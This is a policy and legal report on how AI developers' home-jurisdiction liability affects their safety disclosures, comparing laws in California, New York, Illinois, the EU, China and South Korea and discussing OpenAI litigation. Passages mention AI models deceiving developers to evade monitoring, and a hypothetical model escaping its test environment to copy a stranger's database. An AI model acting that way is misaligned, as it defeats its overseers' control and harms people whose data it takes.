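# How Home-Jurisdiction Liability Shapes Safety Disclosure by AI Developers Operating Across Borders

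## What AI developers disclose about safety and what could bind them to it

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network, and they largely decide how much of the results to share. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test, evaluate and monitor their models.

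Law can narrow that choice, but a frontier developer offers its models in dozens of countries, and each can write its own rules. One place, the developer's home jurisdiction, usually has the most power over the company because the company has its legal registration, headquarters or assets there. Anywhere else that the developer offers its models, or where they cause harm, is a host jurisdiction. A regulator, customer or insurer deciding whether to trust a developer's safety statements therefore has to ask how far the home jurisdiction's liability rules bind what the developer says.

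### Four kinds of disclosure

A safety framework is a developer's published statement of how it assesses and limits severe risks. Much of it consists of what Bengio and colleagues call if-then commitments. For instance, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help novices make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer adds stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. In early 2026, OpenAI's framework had two levels of danger. A model at the "High" level needed safeguards, and if a model reached the "Critical" level, OpenAI would halt further development until the safeguards met a stricter standard.

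A system card covers a single model. The developer publishes it at release, with the results of the tests it ran beforehand, basic facts about training and the model's known limitations. Readers who want to check whether a company did what it promised in its framework usually start with the system card.

Developers file incident reports when something has gone wrong, and the events that count differ from law to law. In California, one such event is a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Incident reports are the most awkward of the four for a company, since a report of a failure may later help someone sue over it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI seems to have been written with this worry in mind. In its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life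 Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

Securities filings are written for investors. A company listed on a stock exchange files regular reports with a securities regulator, and a company about to list files a long document describing its business and its risks. These filings are generally public, but they cover safety only where it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A developer that stays private usually doesn't have to file such reports.

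For the other three, the same information can be public in one place and confidential in another. The table compares California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, with the EU's Code. The text of SB 53 appears in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary way to show compliance with binding duties. The AI Office is the European Commission body that oversees general-purpose models.

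| Disclosure | California | European Union, under the Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | Public. The developer posts it online and may redact trade secrets and security details. | Confidential. The developer sends it to the AI Office. |
| System card | Public. The developer posts it when it releases the model. | Confidential. The AI Office receives a separate model report before release. |
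| Incident report | Confidential. It goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which publishes anonymised summaries from 2027. | Confidential. It goes to the AI Office. |

The Code allows developers to publish their frameworks and system cards as well, and the large American companies do so. But in both places outsiders cannot read incident reports, which would reveal the most about an actual failure. California's legislature explained that these reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a fair reason for confidentiality. Confidentiality also means that, although journalists and rivals can compare a framework with a system card, they cannot compare either with what the company told the state.

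### From voluntary promises to binding laws

Nearly all safety disclosure was voluntary until 2025. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House, one of which was to report publicly on capabilities and safety. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The UK government encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 summit, as it explained in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks before the following summit, in France. The Seoul text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also calls on developers to share with trusted parties, including their "home governments", any details too sensitive to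 publish. It defines home governments by the location of a developer's headquarters. Binding rules followed in the EU and some US states. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement due a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, New York signed its own law that December, and Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026).

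In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories of the eight commitments on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy a model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

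Wang and colleagues based these figures only on what the companies themselves had published. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof that they complied. Some may have complied without publishing evidence, and they had good reason not to publish details of their weight security. Outsiders cannot tell these companies from ones that did nothing, and the White House created no way to check.

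California's legislature found in SB 53 that voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient enough. The law follows the "trust but verify" approach described in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). As Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, the state trusts developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies the means to check. How well the checking works is still unclear, and early in 2026 Bengio and colleagues thought it too soon to assess the new laws in detail.

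### Harm liability and disclosure liability

A developer can face legal action over safety in two ways. The first is harm liability, which is responsibility for damage that a model or its developer causes. Victims typically bring these cases. In December 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft faced a wrongful-death claim from the estate of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*, the estate alleges that ChatGPT contributed to her son's delusions, which ended in a murder-suicide, and that OpenAI released the model despite known safety issues. If a court takes up the allegation about known safety issues, OpenAI's internal test results become evidence.

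Disclosure liability is responsibility for a false, misleading or missing statement, whether or not anyone came to harm. The driverless-car company Cruise faced this liability after a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran her over, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her more than 20 feet. Cruise's written report to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, left out the dragging, as did another report ten days after the crash. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to providing a false record and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. NHTSA separately imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reports. Both penalties were for Cruise's reporting failures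 and did not compensate the woman for her injuries.

In October 2026 eight US states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI, each alleging both that it misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and that the chatbot endangers the state's residents, which the states call a public nuisance. No court has established the allegations, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). OpenAI points to the age-specific protections it has introduced, and its spokesperson told reporters that no system is perfect, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). None of the eight states is California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, so all the suits come from host jurisdictions.

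Harm liability can also give force to promises that no statute covers. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that voluntary safety standards already carry legal weight in the United States, because courts judge negligence by what would have been reasonable, and following common practice is not a complete defence. In their example, a 1932 case, a court held that a tugboat without a working radio receiver had breached its duty of care. Most tugs had no receiver either, but one was cheap compared with the cargo that was lost. By the same reasoning, a court could ask whether an AI developer that ignored a published standard had taken reasonable care. The analogy is plausible, though a developer could dispute that any particular standard defines reasonable care in so young a field. Kierans and colleagues also point out that victims struggle to establish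 liability when a company's testing is opaque. Harm liability therefore works better where disclosure is already good.

### When home liability binds

Suppose a developer called Tarn is incorporated in Singapore, has its managers and engineers in Canada, sells access to its model in thirty countries, and is not listed on any stock exchange. During a safety test, the model gets out of its test environment and copies records from a stranger's database. (Singer and colleagues note that real models have gained unauthorised access to external databases.) Tarn's engineers close the gap and tell their managers, but nobody outside the company knows. Next month, Tarn will publish a system card for the same model.

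Whether Tarn discloses the episode depends partly on its character and partly on its customers, who might leave on hearing of it or might value the candour. The law's influence is harder to see. Some of the thirty host countries may have a rule that covers the event, but Tarn has few assets in most of them that a court could seize. It is registered in Singapore, while its people and probably its money are in Canada. Because Tarn is not listed, no securities regulator expects regular reports from it. Home liability can credibly bind Tarn only if four conditions hold.

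A court needs a clear duty to enforce. It could do nothing with a rule to "be transparent", and many promises in this field are nearly that loose. Wang and colleagues had to write their own scoring criteria because the White House text gave no way to decide whether a company had done enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve safety frameworks and found commitments so vague that it was difficult to determine whether companies had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%, triple the current median. This vagueness matters more now that California can penalise a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, because the duty is only as precise as the developer's wording.

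A breach must also have a real chance of being discovered. In the Cruise case, NHTSA found the omission after viewing video it had requested from the company. The regulator knew what to ask for because a crash on a city street has witnesses and a known time and place. A failed test on a company's own servers may leave no trace outside the company. Outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, according to Bengio and colleagues, partly because little information is public and no standard external audit exists. At a company like Tarn, breaches may be most likely to come to light through employees who report problems.

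Then the penalty has to outweigh the gain from silence. In the simplest version, a company that cares only about money discloses when

p × F > G

where p is the chance that someone discovers the silence, F is the total cost to the company if they do, and G is what it gains by keeping quiet. SB 53 caps its civil penalty at $1 million per violation. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery, that cap is worth $100,000 in expectation, and a delayed release could easily cost a large developer more. The law's heaviest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, for whom $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's sales. The fine alone looks weak. But F also includes lost customers, damages in any later lawsuit and the attention of other regulators, so a small fine can still matter if it sets off the rest.

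Finally, the company must have no easy way to avoid the obligation. A purely voluntary commitment is the easiest to avoid, since the company can decline to sign or can sign and do little. Avoiding a binding law takes more effort. Tarn might move its headquarters, put the risky work in another subsidiary, or keep a model out of the countries with the strictest rules. Arranging a business so that a weaker rule applies is called regulatory arbitrage, and its appeal depends on how its cost compares with the cost of disclosing. A company with five hundred engineers in one city may find it easy to move on paper but very expensive to relocate them.

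Judging an actual developer takes several steps, each of which tests one or more of these conditions. Identifying its home jurisdiction shows which courts can collect a penalty. Listing its duties there and in the host countries shows whether any of them is clear enough to breach. Weighing its incentives means comparing the penalty with the gain from silence. The records of other multinational companies, along with what OpenAI and Anthropic reported after their testing incidents of 2026, show how firms behave when the law requires them to disclose bad news and someone might check. Looking for ways the developer could avoid the duty or the penalty tests the last condition. A foreign stock listing could supply a duty and a penalty that the home jurisdiction lacks, if the company accepts the risk of punishment there in return for investors' trust. Tarn has no such listing, so the first step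 is to settle whether its home is Singapore or Canada.

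## Identifying a developer's home jurisdiction and the courts that can reach it

Tarn's home jurisdiction is Canada, where all its managers, engineers and test logs are. Singapore's courts could hear a claim against the company because it is registered there, and Singapore law sets its directors' duties. But a claimant who won the case might find no money to collect in Singapore and nobody to question.

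Five facts usually determine a developer's home jurisdiction and which courts can reach it: where the company is registered, where its senior managers work, where its staff train and test the models, where it keeps its assets, and who controls it. Registration decides whose company law the directors must follow. In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), the US Supreme Court defined a company's principal place of business as the headquarters from which executives actually run it, so a mailing address is not enough. Test records, and the people who wrote them, are usually at the place of development. The location of assets matters because a claimant who wins still has to collect. A controlling parent may have both the money and the final authority over decisions. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London, but its owner, Alphabet, is a Delaware company run from California.

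When the facts conflict, registration deserves the least weight, because a company can register in a place where it does nothing else. Here are the five facts for OpenAI and Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models.

| | OpenAI | Alibaba |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registration | Delaware | Cayman Islands |
| Headquarters | San Francisco, California | Hangzhou, China |
| Development | Mainly California | Mainly China |
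| Assets | Largely the United States | Largely China |
| Control | A Delaware nonprofit with its headquarters in California | No parent; a partnership of senior managers nominates most of the board |
| Home | California, with Delaware second | China |

The choice between California and Delaware makes little practical difference for OpenAI, because courts in each US state generally enforce judgments from the others. The choice between the Cayman Islands and mainland China matters a great deal for Alibaba. A Cayman court can rule on the duties of Alibaba's directors, but most of what a claimant would want is in mainland China, where courts enforce foreign judgments only under a treaty or on the basis of reciprocity, and have rarely done so. China's Data Security Law of 2021 also forbids organisations to give foreign courts data stored in the country without official approval. Because Alibaba's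 shares trade in New York, American investors can also sue the company in US courts, within limits the Supreme Court set in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010).

### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and has run its business through a for-profit subsidiary since 2019. In December 2024 it proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had the power to object because OpenAI was a charity. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state, even when the charity is registered elsewhere.

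In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to OpenAI's revised restructuring plan. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose in its charter, and the nonprofit kept the power to appoint its directors. The terms are in a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025).

OpenAI's strongest promises concern who decides about safety. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. OpenAI must give the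 attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

OpenAI's disclosure promises are more limited. It must publish a report at least once a year showing progress toward its mission. Its senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. OpenAI must also provide timely information about its operations. None of this requires it to publish test results or system cards, or to report incidents. Officials could ask about these at a quarterly meeting, but the public would not necessarily learn the answers.

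The memorandum remains in force until OpenAI and the attorney general agree in writing to end it. The nonprofit's control over the company is less secure because it depends on a special class of shares that the nonprofit's board can choose to give up. Disputes under the memorandum go to the San Francisco Superior Court, where the attorney general filed a separate suit against OpenAI in November 2026 over a testing incident, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach and gives members of the public no express right to enforce it, so enforcement depends on how closely the attorney general's office monitors OpenAI and how willing it is to sue.

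OpenAI's promise to stay in California is conditional. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* reported that the company had pledged to remain in the state, but the memorandum makes its agreement to keep both headquarters there subject to its directors' duties under Delaware law and to the nonprofit board's ability to advance the mission. Another clause requires the nonprofit to give 21 days' written notice before it consents to moving either headquarters out of California, which would be unnecessary if the memorandum banned such a move outright.

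Critics concentrated on whether the nonprofit would use its powers. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a group of legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee, called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan but pointed out that, with one exception, the same people sat on both boards. The memorandum requires a second exception within a year, and annual training for directors who serve on both. The group also found that the committee's powers were either loosely defined or set out in a September 2024 document that OpenAI had not published. It doubted that part-time directors could oversee a company with thousands of employees unless the committee had its own staff.

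The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, told CalMatters that the committee needed more independence.

These criticisms seem right about the weak points, but the agreements still give California and Delaware power over OpenAI that they wouldn't have over most of its rivals. An attorney general can't use charity law to bargain with a developer that was never a charity and has no charitable parent, so the agreements are weak evidence of how tightly either state binds other developers with the same two home states.

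### Who can sue a developer, and where

An American court can hear a case only if it has personal jurisdiction, meaning power over the defendant. One type, general jurisdiction, covers any claim against the defendant, including claims about events abroad. In *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), Argentine residents sued the German carmaker in California, alleging that its Argentine subsidiary had helped the military dictatorship kidnap and kill workers. They relied on an American subsidiary's California sales, which made up 2.4% of Daimler's worldwide total. The Supreme Court held that the case could not proceed there because Daimler was not "at home" in California. For general jurisdiction, a company is normally at home only where it is incorporated or has its principal place of business.

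By that test, OpenAI is at home in Delaware and California, while Alibaba is not at home in any US state. In a state where a company is not at home, courts need specific jurisdiction, which means the claim must arise from or relate to what the company does there. The eight states' lawsuits against OpenAI in October 2026 fit this rule because each state's complaint concerns its own residents.

Foreign courts can also have jurisdiction over OpenAI, even where it has no office. Canadian news organisations are suing it in Ontario for using their articles to train its models. Ontario's Court of Appeal let the case continue because some of the OpenAI companies advertised, made contracts and licensed their tools to customers there, according to Bennett Jones' *Ontario Court Of Appeal Confirms Jurisdiction Over OpenAI* (2026). The court also accepted jurisdiction over companies that owned the alleged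 wrongdoers, since they may have profited from the conduct. It rejected OpenAI's argument that the United States was clearly the better place for the case, as Oyen Wiggs' *Goliath v. Goliath* (2026) explains.

An American court that has jurisdiction can still dismiss a case under a doctrine called forum non conveniens, if a foreign court is available and would be a much more suitable place to hear it. The judge compares practical matters, such as where the witnesses are, and then each place's public interest in the dispute. In *Piper Aircraft Co. v. Reyno* (1981), the Supreme Court allowed a judge to dismiss a case about an air crash in Scotland so that Scottish courts could hear it, although the plane's manufacturer was American and Scottish law was less generous to the victims' families. A federal judge in New York likewise dismissed claims over the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal in favor of India's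 courts, on condition that the American parent company, Union Carbide, accept their jurisdiction.

Within the EU, claimants can sue a company in the member state where it has its registered seat, central administration or principal place of business. In *Owusu v. Jackson* (2005), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a court that has jurisdiction on this basis may not decline it just because a court outside the EU would be more convenient. A claimant from Brazil could therefore sue Mistral, a French AI developer, in France with little risk that the court would decline the case in favor of one in Brazil.

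A court that hears a case may have to apply another country's law. EU courts choose the law for most injury claims under a regulation known as Rome II. Its general rule is to apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, wherever the conduct that caused it took place. A separate rule for defective products usually leads to the law of the victim's home country if the product was on sale there. So a French court hearing the Brazilian's claim against Mistral would probably apply Brazilian law. It would still use French procedure, because Rome II leaves most questions of evidence and procedure to the court hearing the case.

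The law of the place of damage will soon become much more favourable to claimants in Europe. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software and AI systems as products, as Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) explains, and a claimant does not have to prove that the producer was careless. Member states must apply the directive to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. In England, a stand-alone AI system probably falls outside the product liability statute, so an injured user would usually have to prove negligence.

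The rules on evidence in the EU's revised Product Liability Directive matter most for disclosure. A claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the producer to hand over relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. If the producer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or that it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The producer can rebut each of these presumptions.

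If a chatbot gives a user in Lyon dangerous medical advice and the user sues the American developer in France, the French judge can't easily seize the developer's test records in San Francisco. But under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, the judge can presume a defect if the developer doesn't produce them. However, the directive covers only claims by individuals for death, injury, property damage or lost personal data. A company can also avoid disclosing its records by accepting the presumption and paying the damages.

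### Foreign claimants in the parent company's courts

People harmed abroad have often preferred to sue in the home jurisdiction of the company that controlled the operation, and what a parent company has published about itself can help their case. In *Vedanta Resources PLC v. Lungowe* (2019), about 1,800 Zambian villagers alleged that a copper mine had polluted their water and farmland. They sued the mine's Zambian owner and its English parent, Vedanta, which had published group-wide environmental standards and described how it supervised its subsidiaries' compliance with them. The UK Supreme Court held that a parent does not owe a duty merely because it owns a subsidiary, but may owe one if it takes over, supervises or advises on the relevant activity, or if it publicly claims more supervision than it exercises. The court found the published material enough to make the villagers' case arguable.

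The court thought that Zambia would otherwise have been the proper place for the case. It let the claim proceed in England because the villagers had no realistic way to fund such complex litigation at home, where few lawyers had the right experience. Vedanta settled in 2021 without admitting liability.

In *Okpabi v. Royal Dutch Shell* (2021), more than 40,000 people from the Niger Delta sued over oil spills. Shell's parent company was then registered in England and headquartered in the Netherlands. The Court of Appeal had stopped the claim against the parent, partly because it doubted that group-wide policies could create a duty of care. The Supreme Court reversed that decision and held that no general rule prevents such policies from creating one. It also faulted the lower courts for judging the claim before the claimants had seen Shell's internal documents, which were likely to show how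 much control the parent had.

Both judgments established only that the claims were arguable, and neither binds a court in California, but the reasoning fits AI quite well. A safety framework is a published group-wide policy that typically describes who checks for danger and who can stop a release. If a foreign subsidiary sold the model that caused harm, a claimant could cite the framework as evidence that the parent had taken charge of safety. The OpenAI nonprofit's publicly documented power to halt releases is control of this kind.

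### The British Columbia claims against OpenAI

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account the previous June over conversations about gun violence, but she opened a second one. OpenAI did not tell the police, because it concluded that the threat fell below its threshold for doing so (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

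The mother of a badly wounded 12-year-old sued OpenAI first, filing in British Columbia in March, according to The Canadian Press' *Tumbler Ridge MP backs mother's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). By late April, her lawyers had dropped that case and moved to California. According to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026), they moved because Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000 and because, they said, the families of wrongfully killed children could in most cases recover nothing under the province's compensation statute.

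Seven suits reached the federal court in San Francisco that month, and lawyers announced 30 more in September, according to Chiang (2026), in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*. On 21 September, the province and the local school district sued in the same court. They allege negligence and a defective product, and they want OpenAI to pay for a new school, among other things. The province could have sued in its own courts but chose the developer's. Its attorney general said it had filed in California because that was where OpenAI knew that something serious was happening in the chats, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*.

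OpenAI asked the judge to send the cases to British Columbia. Its motions, described by Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, closely follow the forum non conveniens test. OpenAI argued that the witnesses and records were in the province, and that the province's interest in understanding the tragedy far outweighed California's general interest in regulating companies based there. The individual claimants replied that nearly everyone who had reviewed the shooter's account was in California. The province made a similar point about the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records, according to Capriel (2026) in *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*. OpenAI was arguing in California that one dispute belonged in Canada while arguing in Ontario that another belonged in the United States. The two cases differ, and defendants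 commonly argue for the court that suits them, but the pattern suggests that OpenAI's lawyers expect the choice of court to matter.

In November OpenAI added arguments against all 41 suits. It said that the First Amendment, the US constitutional protection for speech, covers conversations with chatbots, and that the company had no duty to warn the police. As of 5 December 2026, no decision on dismissal had been reported.

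The litigation has already forced some disclosure. A court in OpenAI's home jurisdiction ordered the company to release the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats, which it had refused to show British Columbia's government. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep the logs secret and allowed only narrow redactions, such as instructions for making weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, but the judge noted that nobody from the province had raised a privacy interest and that its government opposed the secrecy. The logs were to become public on 8 December, as Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* reported. Chat logs are not safety tests, however, and some of these had already appeared in the press.

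### If liability follows the place of harm, what does the home add?

One could object that the developer's home hardly matters for harm liability. Rome II usually applies the law of the place where the damage occurred. Ontario's judges accepted a case against a company with no office in the province, and the new EU directive lets local courts penalise a producer that withholds evidence. A large developer also earns money in many countries, so a foreign claimant may find assets to seize without going to California. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, goes further and argues that no country's liability rules suit harms that cross borders. Tran's examples include an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. He never sued, but the episode raised questions about which court would hear the case and which law would apply.

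The objection is largely right about the amount of compensation and the standard of care, since even a California judge might apply British Columbia's law to parts of the Tumbler Ridge cases. It is much weaker on enforcement. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order in *Google v. Equustek* that required Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide, but a federal court in California, at Google's request, ruled that the order was unenforceable in the United States. California courts generally enforce foreign awards of damages, but the state's statute on foreign money judgments excludes fines and other penalties. A foreign regulator that fines a developer therefore has to collect from assets within its own jurisdiction or threaten to bar the company from its market.

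Evidence also tends to be in the developer's home jurisdiction. Under a federal statute, a US district court can order a person or company in its district to give testimony or documents for use in a foreign case. A claimant in Ontario who needs an engineer in San Francisco to testify may therefore have to ask a judge in San Francisco, who has discretion to refuse. A home court hearing the case can directly order the company to produce documents and punish it for hiding them. The court can also order a company to change its conduct, not only to pay damages. If a judge ordered OpenAI to change how it tests models, the people who would have to obey are mostly in California.

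Home-jurisdiction liability depends on the home courts being willing to act. If the judge in San Francisco sends the Tumbler Ridge cases to British Columbia, the claimants will lose much of the advantage they sought by suing in California, though she could attach conditions, such as a promise to produce documents. China's restrictions on sending evidence abroad could make Alibaba's home jurisdiction an obstacle for claimants. A user in Germany harmed by a Qwen model would probably do better to sue in Germany, rely on the directive's presumptions and look for Alibaba's assets in Europe.

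## Listing what each jurisdiction requires a developer to disclose

A home court can punish a developer for failing to disclose only if a law required disclosure, and such laws are recent. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Three American states have since passed their own requirements, and a South Korean law with safety duties took effect in January 2026.

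The table compares these six jurisdictions as of December 2026. California's column is based on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). New York's is based on the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which replaced the original text of the state's RAISE Act, and Illinois's is based on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315.

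| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union | China | South Korea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 | August 2023 | January 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers that train with more than 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds | Same thresholds | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; incident duty only for models with systemic risk | Companies offering generative AI to the mainland public | AI businesses; safety duties above 10^26 operations |
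| Public disclosure | Safety framework, transparency report | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training content | No safety documents | Notice to users that a service uses AI |
| Confidential disclosure | Incidents; summaries of risk from internal use | Same | Same | Incidents; technical documents on request | Illegal content and illegal use | Results of risk management |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office | Government authorities | Ministry of Science and ICT |
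| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | No number of days | No duty to report single incidents |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Set by other laws | ₩30 million (about $20,000) |
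| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Ministry of Science and ICT |

### Who has to disclose

The three state laws define a frontier developer by the amount of computation it uses in training. The threshold is 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The $500 million revenue threshold for a *large* frontier developer counts the previous year's revenue of every company under common control, so a laboratory with few sales can still be large if it belongs to a group with enough revenue.

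Under California's SB 53, every frontier developer must report incidents to the state and publish a basic transparency report, which gives a model's release date, languages, intended uses and a few similar facts. Only large developers must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments, and only they face the main penalties. A startup that trains a frontier model but has only $100 million in annual sales must therefore report incidents, though the law sets no fine if it doesn't.

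The EU's AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market. Heavier duties, including incident reports, apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the American threshold, so some developers must report incidents to the EU but don't have to disclose anything to California.

China's interim measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public on the mainland, but not research that isn't offered to that public. South Korea's AI Basic Act applies its safety duties to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it requires foreign companies with enough Korean users or revenue to appoint a representative in the country.

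### What the public can read

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, the use of outside testers, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

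New York lists the same subjects as California. The one difference in wording is that a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while a California framework describes how the developer "approaches" it. That may make a vague framework harder to defend in New York, although no court has yet considered either phrase.

All three states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt.

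From 2028, Illinois also requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

The audit tests compliance only with the section of the Act on frameworks and transparency reports, while the duty to report incidents is in another section. An auditor would probably look at incident handling anyway, because every framework must describe it and the developer must follow its framework. But the Act doesn't expressly require anyone to compare the developer's incident log with what the developer told the state.

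EU law requires much less publication. Article 53 of the AI Act (July 2026 version, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 53* page) requires providers to write technical documentation that includes test results, but they give it to the AI Office and national authorities only on request. Companies that build products on the model receive information about its abilities and limits. The public receives a summary of the training data, which has little to do with safety testing. Most open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk.

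The rules in China and South Korea give the public little additional information. Chinese providers must give users a channel for complaints and, according to Wei and Heim, report "illegal content" to the authorities. That category covers what a service produces, including political content. A Chinese developer could find that its model helps novices make weapons and have no clear duty under these measures to tell the public. South Korean developers above the computing threshold must submit the results of their risk management to the ministry and have a system for monitoring safety incidents, but the Act doesn't require them to report each incident separately.

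### Deadlines and penalties

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it, but the legislature did not define that word. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has, so a developer gains little by postponing its formal conclusion. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test.

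All three states set a shorter deadline of 24 hours for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, which the developer must report to an appropriate authority, such as the police. This rule probably wouldn't have covered the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, even if SB 53 had been in force at the time, because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and a user talking about gun violence doesn't fit that definition.

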